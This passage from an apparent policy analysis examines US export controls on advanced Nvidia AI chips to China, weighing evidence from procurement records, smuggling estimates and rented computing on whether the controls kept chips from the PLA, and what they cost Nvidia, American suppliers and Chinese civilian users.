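The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models suggests another argument for refusing every Chinese buyer, even if inspections improved. Suppose a Chinese internet company with no military customers buys 10,000 A100s. It truthfully tells the seller that it will use them to train a language model, and an American inspector later finds every chip in the right building. The company then sells access to the model to customers that include a PLA contractor, or rents spare time on the chips to a weapons laboratory. The PLA gets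 much of the benefit of the chips, although nobody has resold one or lied about the purchase.

Licence conditions, such as forbidding the company to serve military customers, would have been hard to enforce. Officials would have needed to know who was using the company's services, possibly through intermediaries, years after the sale. Conditions on the company's customers also could not stop the military from using a model that the company had already published for anyone to download.

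This argument is stronger than the one about hidden buyers, because it holds even if officials can identify every PLA unit and front company in China. It also depends less on fusion, since any armed force can buy software from commercial firms and a formal policy of cooperation only makes such purchases more likely. The argument is weaker if the PLA can download an equally good model from a developer outside China, because refusing chips to the Chinese company would then deny the PLA little.

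The argument also changes the purpose of the controls. If the danger comes from what honest civilian companies produce, officials have to limit China's total supply of computing power. Denying AI to the Chinese military then requires almost the same policy as slowing the Chinese AI industry.

### The aim of a larger lead

Some officials wanted to slow Chinese progress for its own sake. The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain technologies. In a speech in September 2022, between the letters and the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that this was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large a lead as possible".

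If officials wanted the largest possible lead over China in AI, they had a reason to refuse even Chinese companies that they were certain would never work with the PLA. A company that uses A100s to improve its shopping recommendations still trains engineers and develops methods that bring China closer to the American frontier.

Kendler tied the October 2022 rule more closely to Sullivan's aim than to any difficulty in screening buyers. She summarised his position and said the new measures were meant to achieve exactly that. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security also described the controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy, and explained that technology useful for sensitive military purposes was advancing quickly.

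Outside analysts went further. In *Where the Chips Fall*, Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher wrote that officials had designed the controls to degrade China's AI capabilities over time. In the essay where he made the case about fusion, Allen also wrote that the administration was trying to strangle the Chinese AI industry. He pointed out that the administration meant to hold the thresholds constant, so Chinese buyers would fall further behind each year as chips elsewhere improved.

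The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its aims more narrowly. In the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said his goal was to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". BIS later denied that the controls were meant to protect American industry from competition. Kendler said officials had chosen the products narrowly to minimize the effect on trade.

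The rule's design is weaker evidence for choosing between these accounts than it first appears. For example, even officials who cared only about the PLA would have wanted the limits on chipmaking equipment, which look aimed at an entire industry, because Chinese factories could otherwise have replaced the missing American chips. Allen made this point about the August letters, arguing that they would have made little sense without the measures that followed.

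The thresholds also don't make clear whether BIS was targeting military or commercial uses. Many weapons use modest processors, and BIS acknowledged in 2023 that some Chinese systems may not need the most advanced chips. BIS aimed the limit at large data centres and supercomputers by covering only chips with very fast connections to other chips. PLA researchers might use such machines to simulate a hypersonic missile, and commercial laboratories use them to train large AI models.

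BIS gave companies no way to qualify for AI chips by proving that their use was civilian. It already had a model for this in the validated end-user list, which it created in 2007. It even presumed that it would deny licences for American companies' data centres in China, which it could have checked more easily than any Chinese firm's. This suggests that officials were not worried only about concealed military buyers. They may have feared that even honest owners would serve military customers, or they may have wanted less advanced computing in China altogether.

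The difficulty of screening probably contributed to the country-wide limit but did not decide it alone. If officials had had a perfect list of every Chinese buyer with military ties, Allen's argument about diversion would have allowed them to let the other buyers have A100s, while Sullivan's argument would still have led them to refuse. Kendler's account of the measures' purpose suggests that they would have refused, though the public record doesn't show how officials weighed these reasons in private.

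Military-civil fusion mattered to both arguments. Officials who believed the PLA could draw freely on Chinese companies had reason to treat a commercial lead in AI as a military one. Without that belief, Sullivan's aim would have been much harder to present as a matter of national security.

### Chinese companies outside China

The 2022 rule covered every buyer in China but did not cover Chinese buyers elsewhere. An American company needed a licence for chips for a data centre in Shanghai, but a Chinese company did not need one for a data centre in India. Allen noticed this within days and imagined Chinese cloud companies ordering ten per cent more chips than they needed for dozens of data centres abroad, then smuggling the surplus into China.

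By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had seen credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Its new rule, which took effect on 17 November, required licences to ship the most powerful chips to many more countries. *Where the Chips Fall* counts 43 besides China.

For most of these countries, officials would presume approval. But they would presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau, or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS also widened an existing end-use control to cover Chinese companies' operations outside China.

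A company can expect to be refused a licence if the chips would go to China or if its parent company is Chinese. A German company that wants chips for Shanghai can expect a refusal, and so can a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Riyadh. A Saudi company with a data centre in Riyadh also needs a licence for the same chips, but it can expect to get one.

With this change, sellers again had to investigate their customers, at least outside China. They had to find out where a customer's ultimate parent was based, which is usually easier than finding out whether one of the customer's laboratories has a navy contract. A front company with no Chinese owner could still pass this test.

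BIS also closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800. It dropped connection speed from the definition, so a computing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, including the A800, which scores 4,992. BIS added a measure of computing power relative to chip size to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

The 2023 rule did not yet restrict rented computing. A commenter had warned that Chinese users could run their work on machines in other countries, including the United States. BIS shared the concern but only asked for more advice on what to do. The Chinese subsidiary in Riyadh could expect a refusal if it tried to buy the chips, even if it had no military business, but it could still rent time on the Saudi company's chips.

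## Did the country-wide limits keep chips from the military?

After October 2022, an American company needed a licence to sell an A100 to anyone in China, so a PLA unit could not legally avoid the requirement by keeping its name off the order. PLA units still asked for American chips by name, and Chinese companies agreed to supply them. How many chips the units received is much harder to establish.

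Most of the evidence comes from Chinese procurement notices. These are either requests, which describe what a unit wants to buy, or awards, which name the winning supplier and usually the price. Baptista (2026) reports in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill an order before they announce the winner, so an award is better evidence than a request. But even an award doesn't prove delivery, because a supplier that seemed capable may still fail to find the chips, especially if someone has to smuggle them into the country.

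### What WireScreen counted

WireScreen, a company that sells data on the owners and business links of Chinese firms, announced the findings of the largest study of PLA demand for these chips in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (June 2026). John Costello, a former White House cyber official who now works there, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records list a chip model, and Costello traced 374 supplier firms behind the transactions.

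Customers pay WireScreen to uncover hidden suppliers, so it benefits if people think these suppliers are a serious problem. Its counts may still be right, but its wording goes further than its evidence. The announcement says that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and Costello told *The New York Times* that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But the *Times* article *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the records document suppliers agreeing to deliver, not the final delivery. The Wire China describes the 540 records as cases of units seeking particular models, and adds that they don't indicate whether controlled items reached the military. Some of the chips very probably arrived, but records of requests and awards cannot prove it.

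| Chip | Records naming it | When most Chinese buyers could have it without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Until August 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | For about a year, until late 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Never |
| H800 (the H100's version for China) | 17 | For part of 2023 |

These figures count records rather than chips, and one record may cover anything from a single workstation to a room full of servers. The A100 figure also combines notices from before and after the limit, so it does not measure the limit's effect. The H100 figure is the most useful because American officials restricted that chip before Nvidia began selling it. Nearly all of the 58 records must therefore come from a time when Chinese buyers needed a licence to import an H100 lawfully and officials' policy was to refuse one by default.

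The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. The largest was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. In January 2024, one of its units in Beijing sought four servers with A100 chips that had to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. In the biggest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology chose Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, to supply a cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million. The announcement doesn't give the award date or identify the chips in the servers, so it is unclear whether this contract shows that the limits failed.

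Some buyers and suppliers tried to hide the chips. Military units often asked for Nvidia processors inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA approves, so that the order looked like a domestic purchase. The Wire China reports that in late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a contract for building work. One supplier switched from food trading to GPU distribution on the day it changed its name. An American compliance officer screening for defence companies would have had little reason to check a food trader.

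### Failed tenders and a year's delay

The limits did make buying harder. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, reports "friction and shortages", including failed tenders and suppliers that ran short. The clearest case is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute that was already on the Entity List. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, it could not complete some of its tenders for American AI hardware and had to reissue them in another form.

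Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt. Units lowered some of their technical requirements and bought through new kinds of companies, and each extra intermediary presumably took a margin.

It is hard to say how large the effect was, because tenders also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a low budget or too few bidders, and WireScreen's published findings don't show what share of the PLA's chip tenders failed before or after October 2022. The Jiangnan Institute had been on the Entity List since 2019 but seems to have struggled more after the country-wide limit began, which is some evidence that limiting everyone's supply hurt a known military buyer in a way that listing it by name had not.

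### What PLA units and universities ordered in 2025 and 2026

PLA laboratories were still asking for restricted chips long after that first year. In their April 2026 article for CSET, McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics (presumably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors) with the help of language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two months later, another request was for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they acknowledge that they cannot judge from such documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

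Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary servers. That is far too few to train a leading model, but plenty to run a published model or adapt it to a specialised task.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group in Washington, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The orders often bundled the chips with many other products, and the sellers were often regional resellers without Nvidia credentials. C4ADS believes the true number of chips is much higher, because it covered only about six months and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents it reviewed.

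These are contracts, and few of them are plainly military. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four A100s for a communications management platform. In another, Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking equipment for a hospital's AI system, though C4ADS notes that the university has indirect ties to the defence industry. A third is a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded. The 56 chips are good evidence that Chinese institutions could still find sellers. They are much weaker evidence about the PLA, unless one assumes that the PLA can use whatever a Chinese university owns, which is the claim about fusion that the evidence was supposed to test.

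Northwestern Polytechnical University is a stronger case, because it is one of the Seven Sons and works on military aircraft and missiles. In October 2026 its management school bought two H200s, a more capable successor to the H100, for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to Baptista. American officials had begun to license some H200 sales to China that January, so these two may have entered the country lawfully, though the university was still on the Entity List. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities buying restricted chips in similarly small numbers, including Shenzhen University, which bought three H100s.

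An award notice may not identify the exact product. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a $22,000 award by a supercomputing centre on the Entity List. The award covered "one batch" of two Nvidia products, including the RTX 5090 graphics card. The standard card needs a licence for China, but Nvidia also makes special versions for the Chinese market, and the notice does not specify which version the centre ordered or how many.

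Awards to Nvidia's commercial partners call for the same caution, because not every deal included Nvidia products. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* identified at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's partner list that had won bids since 2022 from buyers on the Entity List or with military ties. One partner, Shandong Yiran, had won contracts from a naval aviation university and an unnamed military unit, but said that none of them included Nvidia products.

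### Chips that crossed the border

Using trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Prosecutors have described larger schemes. In one, a group used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

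*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the diverted chips alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists catch about a quarter of what is smuggled. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell.

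Restricted chips reached China in large numbers. Epoch AI doesn't estimate who used them, but commercial companies probably bought most of them, since they need far more chips than any PLA laboratory has publicly requested.

| Source | What it counted | Kind of evidence | Who wanted or received the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireScreen | More than 540 records naming a chip model | Requests and awards | PLA units and other state buyers |
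| McFaul and Bresnick | Sixteen H100s | Request | A PLA laboratory |
| C4ADS | 56 chips | Contracts | Universities and research institutions |
| C4ADS | 50 shipments | Shipments to China and Hong Kong | Unknown |
| Epoch AI | Equivalent of 660,000 H100s | Estimated deliveries to China | Unknown |

None of the sources traces a particular chip from a smuggler's shipment to a PLA unit. They either identify a military buyer without confirming a delivery or have evidence that chips arrived without identifying a military user. Still, given a large grey market, hundreds of PLA requests and suppliers willing to accept the orders, it would be surprising if no smuggled chips had reached the PLA. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) is about right that third-party distributors are "likely" supplying the PLA and that there is no indication that American companies are.

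### Rented computing time

The military can use chips without owning them by renting computing time from a commercial data centre. It sends its program and data over a network, and the data centre's servers run the job and return the results. American export controls mostly apply when somebody ships an item or transfers it to a new holder, and renting computing time involves neither.

The PLA already buys computing time. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract for GPU machine-hours worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells time on its own and other firms' computers, according to WireScreen. McFaul and Bresnick found that in July 2024 another PLA unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, though the request doesn't show that the unit obtained them.

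Renting is also cheap. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for seven months' use of a server with eight H200s. The university paid about the same amount, 437,000 yuan, for each of the two H200s it bought outright that October. Baptista also found an institute at the university paying 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow. The records contain little about where the rented servers were or how their owners had obtained the chips.

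If the servers are in China, a country-wide limit can work only by keeping the chips out of the data centre. Smuggling chips to civilian companies can therefore give the military access to them too, because the owner of a commercial data centre can let any customer use them.

Data centres outside China need a different rule. Chinese firms have used Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, according to a November 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (summarised in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). The same week, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits.

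A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points on the computing score that BIS introduced in 2022. An A100 scores 4,992, so the threshold equals about 2,400 A100s. An order like the 24 A100s for Northwestern Polytechnical would fall far below it unless the data centre's other Chinese customers made up the rest. The rule is therefore much more likely to cover its apparent target, large Chinese developers that train models abroad, than a military laboratory running a modest simulation. It also depends, again, on what the seller knows about someone else's customers.

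### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that this concern was misplaced. In remarks that McFaul and Bresnick quote, he said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and that China does not need them to build its military. He compared this with the American military's distrust of Chinese hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. His argument is sensible on its face, because an army that depends on an enemy's chips risks losing its supply in a crisis and may worry about hidden flaws in them.

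PLA units evidently judged the risk acceptable, since they asked for Nvidia chips by name for at least six years, including after the United States restricted the chips. Their use of domestic-brand servers is particularly hard to reconcile with Huang's account, because it suggests that some buyers wanted Nvidia's chips enough to work around their own military's preference for Chinese equipment.

Nvidia has a better case when it argues that the PLA does not need the chips. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China had millions of domestic chips to spare. The company also said in The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military had requested. Many of the PLA documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and PLA units have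 awarded contracts for systems built on Huawei's chips. Bresnick accepts that some military uses of AI, such as recognising objects in images, do not necessarily require advanced chips.

The comparison with 100,000 chips is misleading, though, because that is the size of cluster a company needs to train a leading general-purpose model. A unit that wants to crack passwords can do useful work on four servers, and Northwestern Polytechnical's engineers sought 24 chips for their simulations. The numbers in the notices may be small because the PLA had small jobs to do, and they exclude whatever it bought in secret.

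China's supply of domestic chips is also less adequate than Nvidia suggests. The congressional commission found that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail Nvidia's and AMD's, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The commission also judged that China lags in memory and in software comparable to Nvidia's CUDA, on which many engineers build their programs. Bresnick cites a forecast that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity of its American competitors' output. China could still reserve enough of those chips for the PLA, but other Chinese users would then have to go without them, and a PLA laboratory with software written for Nvidia chips would have to rewrite it.

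### What supply would have been without the limits

That PLA units kept asking for American chips does not mean the limits failed. Demand for AI computing grew enormously after 2022, everywhere, and without the limits the PLA might have bought many times more. The earlier CSET study, *Silicon Twist*, offers no clean baseline, since its 97 chips came from a different sample of notices from a single year. (In the same study, four months before the country-wide limit, CSET warned that even a nationwide embargo had "potentially serious limitations".)

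WireScreen found the A800 in 70 records during the year or so when the chip was under buyer screening alone. It found the H100, which was under the country-wide limit throughout, in 58 records over about three years, or roughly 19 a year. If the two chips were otherwise alike, this rough comparison would suggest that the country-wide limit cut open military buying by nearly three-quarters.

The H100 is newer and much more expensive than the A800, so a laboratory with a small budget might have preferred the A800 whatever the law. The H800 was also available without a licence for part of 2023, but it appears in only 17 records, so availability alone did not lead to many military orders. Buyers may also have stopped naming restricted chips in public notices once they knew that American researchers were reading the notices. The comparison is slight evidence that the country-wide limit worked,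 but I would not put any weight on the three-quarters figure.

The limits' effect on China as a whole is clearer. The commission called the gap in computing power between the United States and China "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. According to Epoch AI, they imported almost $18 billion of the weakened H20 between its introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for it. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters later found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia processors. Buyers willing to pay smugglers' prices would presumably have bought many more chips at Nvidia's prices.

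Cutting China's total supply of chips does not cut the PLA's supply in proportion, however. Suppose PLA units wanted 5,000 H100s, a number invented for illustration. That is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers brought in. Even if smuggling had matched the lowest estimate and American enforcement had halved it, to 145,000, the PLA would have needed only about 3 per cent of the remaining chips. A military customer with money and political priority could probably have got that many.

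If the PLA wanted to train its own model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would need chips equal to 15 per cent of the central estimate, or more than a third of the lowest, and would have to gather them from many small and unreliable sellers. A country-wide limit is a much bigger obstacle to that project than to the sixteen-chip order of May 2025. The PLA can partly avoid the obstacle by using models that Chinese companies have already trained, but those companies face the same shortage.

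For small orders, the evidence best supports the delay of about a year that Costello described. Bresnick likewise advises American planners to treat export controls as "a delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time.

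## What did the limits cost companies and civilian users?

To slow the PLA's chip purchases, the United States also blocked sales to a far larger number of ordinary customers. Chinese internet companies and hospitals lost access to the same chips, and American companies lost the sales. Several of the best-known estimates of the damage come from companies and trade groups that wanted looser rules, which may have biased their figures.

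### Nvidia's lost sales

When Nvidia disclosed the August 2022 notice, it warned investors that about $400 million of the sales it expected from China that quarter were at risk. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia could lose those sales if customers did not want its alternative products, or if the government delayed licences or refused them to significant customers. McGregor reported that Nvidia's shares fell 6.5 per cent in after-hours trading and AMD's fell 3.7 per cent, although AMD expected no material effect on its business. Nvidia soon had the A800 to offer Chinese customers without a licence, so it probably kept some of the $400 million.

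The 2025 losses were much larger and less hypothetical. On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China even the weakened H20. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and for supplies it had already committed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter.

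Adding these losses together would overstate the damage, because the charge is a cost while the other sums are revenue, and some of the stock Nvidia wrote down would have been sold as part of the missing revenue. That revenue alone comes to about $10.5 billion over two quarters. Without the new requirement, H20s would have made up roughly 15 per cent of Nvidia's sales in each quarter. The charge is an accounting figure for which Nvidia answers to regulators and shareholders, whereas the $8 billion is its own forecast.

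Much of the charge arose because the government changed the limit. Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, so the chip had no obvious buyers elsewhere when the limit was tightened. The same thing had happened to the A800 in 2023. A stricter limit set in 2022 and left unchanged would have reduced Nvidia's early sales further, but it would not have left the company with billions of dollars' worth of chips made for a market it could no longer supply.

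The company's annual report also shows how much of its revenue comes from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. The figures below are from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Financial year ending | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
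| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Sales to Chinese customers doubled in the first full year after BIS tightened the limits in 2023. They fell by about a fifth the next year, when the H20 requirement began. Chinese customers' share of total sales halved mainly because sales elsewhere grew quickly. Even if they had spent another $25 billion in the last year, their share would still have dropped to about 11 per cent.

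The table covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and a Chinese customer may have installed its chips in another country. The table's figures are also not comparable with older ones. PaySpace Magazine's *Nvidia faces ban amidst US-China tech war* put China at 26 per cent of revenue in 2021, but Nvidia counted sales by shipping destination at the time and changed its method only in late 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). All these percentages measure China's share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could have fallen even in the year when its Chinese revenue doubled, if Chinese rivals grew faster.

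Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Demand elsewhere was so strong that other customers may well have taken factory capacity that Nvidia would otherwise have used for China. If so, Nvidia's loss is smaller than the missing Chinese revenue. *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025) reports that Nvidia's managers believe the limits cut the company off from a $50 billion market. That figure is an interested party's estimate of what all sellers together could earn in China.

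In the quarter when Nvidia took the H20 charge, it spent $4.0 billion on research and development, up from $2.7 billion a year earlier, and paid shareholders $14.3 billion through dividends and share buybacks. Nvidia is therefore a poor example for the common objection that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps the United States ahead in chips. The objection could hold for smaller companies with fewer alternatives to their Chinese customers.

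### American companies that supplied listed buyers

The broadest evidence on American suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper first circulated as *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. Crosignani, Han and colleagues identified 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List, then used a commercial database of business relationships to find their American suppliers.

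The economists used the way each supplier's shares normally moved with the market to predict how they would have moved if BIS had not listed one of the supplier's customers. They treated the difference between the predicted and actual movements around the listing date as the effect of the listing. Across 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, suppliers' shares fell on average 2.5 per cent below the prediction within 20 days, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier. Multiplying that loss by the 156 suppliers in the sample gives the study's headline figure of $130 billion.

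The $130 billion fall in market value reflects investors' guesses about profits in all future years, so it is not an annual loss. The total also depends heavily on the biggest companies, because a 2.5 per cent fall in their value is far larger in dollars than the same percentage fall for a small parts maker.

To measure the effect on sales and jobs, the study tracked suppliers for three years before and after a customer was listed and compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customer at the time. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent, relative to the comparison group. Banks charged them higher interest and lent them less in term loans, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. These estimates exclude 17 cases in which a later listing of the same customer hurt the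 supplier's share price more than the first did. Excluding them may tilt the sample towards harmful events, but including them gave similar, noisier results.

None of this measures the country-wide limit on chips. The study covers controls on named buyers, the approach that officials partly abandoned in 2022, and its $130 billion cannot be added to Nvidia's losses. It is more useful as a measure of what the alternative costs. Those who favour screening buyers often assume that it leaves innocent trade alone, and the study found that it does not. After BIS listed one customer, suppliers also became 50 to 75 per cent more likely to end relations with Chinese customers that were on no list. They took on 60 to 68 per cent fewer new Chinese customers. (The starting numbers were low: the average affected supplier ended about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years.)

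Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared an unlisted customer would later be listed or would resell goods to a listed one. If so, doubt about who was buying for whom had some of the effect of a country-wide limit before BIS imposed one. Over three years, the suppliers gained no significant number of customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

### The work of complying

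Under a country-wide limit, sellers have to investigate their Chinese customers less, but they must establish exactly what their own products can do. This was difficult in 2022 because the score that determined whether a chip needed a licence counted "operations", a term that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not defined and that chip designers use in different ways. After a commenter pointed this out, BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it in 2023.

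Another commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could follow the whole October 2022 rule, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by giving up lawful exports. A third said that the rule affected tens of millions of parts, products and technologies, each of which someone would have to label, analyse or otherwise handle. That total covers the controls on chipmaking as well as those on AI chips. The commenters were mostly companies and associations with a stake in the outcome. BIS rejected the claim that hardly anyone could understand the rule, but it simplified the chip thresholds and published five new warning signs to help sellers spot suspicious orders.

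Commenters also complained that BIS had not consulted industry properly beforehand, and one said the bureau's own staff had seemed unready to explain the rule. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, and that a six-month delay would have defeated the rule's purpose by giving Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. This is a fair answer on timing, but BIS's response on costs was less satisfactory. A commenter quoted the 2018 export control law, under which the government is to use such controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". BIS answered that it would invite public comments for a future annual report to Congress, but it did not estimate what the chip limits would cost.

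The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry's revenue, complained after the 2023 changes that BIS had not explained how to tell where a parent company has its headquarters. That location now decided whether a buyer outside China could expect a licence. The association asked whether the place of incorporation was enough or whether sellers had to weigh several factors. It also complained that licensing was uneven. If BIS approves one company's product and not a rival's similar one, the first company may take the customer for years, because manufacturers rarely switch chips once they have designed a product around them. Sellers learned what BIS was approving mainly through rumour and market research.

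According to the association, even foreign customers outside the scope of the rules had begun to choose parts from other countries, so that no American content could "taint" their products. The association's members sell those American parts and would gain from looser rules, so its account of customers' motives needs independent support. The New York Fed study provides a little, since it found American sellers behaving just as cautiously towards Chinese customers that the lists did not cover.

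China bought 35 per cent of the chips that American companies sold in 2022, by the association's count. This is why the industry worried, but the figure includes every kind of chip, and the limits covered only the few most powerful.

### Slower computing for Chinese civilians

The losses of Chinese civilian users are harder to measure in money, because much of the harm was to projects that ran late, ran on weaker chips or never started. McGregor reports that in September 2022 Brady Wang, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, expected that Chinese companies might have to buy older chips and that their progress would slow. The effect was probably mild at first, because for about a year most Chinese buyers could still buy the A800, which had a slower connection to other chips.

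The effect of the A800's slower connection between chips depends on the job. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of training a model on a large cluster of A100s takes eight seconds: six for calculation and then two for exchanging results, with no overlap. The A800's connection runs at two-thirds of the speed, so the exchange would take three seconds and the whole step nine, which makes training take 12.5 per cent longer. If calculation and exchange had each taken four seconds, training would take 25 per cent longer. A hospital that runs a scan-reading program on a single chip would notice no difference.

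From late 2023 the hospital also needed a licence to import an A800, and the chips still available without one were slower at calculation as well. BIS's limit on machines containing restricted chips applies to general-purpose computers, so a restricted chip alone does not make civilian equipment such as a DNA sequencer or a telephone network's router subject to the limit.

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year to January 2025, which shows that civilian companies could still buy many chips. It also suggests that demand was strong, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened the chips they were buying. Other companies turned to the grey market. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is right, a large part of China's civilian industry was paying smugglers' markups, presumably without a warranty or technical support from the manufacturer.

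Buying smuggled chips was riskier for some buyers than for others. A start-up with no business abroad could buy smuggled H100s at little legal risk. A Chinese company with American customers, or a foreign company's laboratory in Shanghai, had much more to lose by breaking American law. The limits therefore weighed most heavily on the civilian buyers that obeyed them, while a PLA unit that needed sixteen chips could buy them from a dealer who ignored the limits. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still built strong models, but it is unclear what they would have built with more computing power.

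### The shift to Chinese chips

Opponents of the limits often say that the largest cost will come later, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei or another Chinese designer and help pay for its next chip. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule had already given China's suppliers of chipmaking materials "a significant boost". BIS accepted that Chinese companies might fill gaps in the market, and said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself.

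The Semiconductor Industry Association explained how this could happen. When the United States restricts only the most advanced products, few customers need a replacement and catching up is enormously expensive, so a Chinese rival has little reason to try and tends to remain a follower. When the restrictions extend to weaker products, many more customers need a local supplier, and the rival can justify investing much more. The association had an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound and fits the H20 better than the A100. Chinese buyers who lost the A100 in 2022 could turn to the A800, another Nvidia chip. When they lost the H20 in April 2025, about $10.5 billion that Nvidia had expected to earn from it over two quarters became available to other sellers.

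The association's evidence of Chinese gains is weaker. It cited a market analysis in which Chinese manufacturers won 47 per cent of equipment tenders from Chinese chip factories between January and August 2023. Those tenders were for machinery, not AI chips, and a single figure for eight months cannot show whether the share had risen or why.

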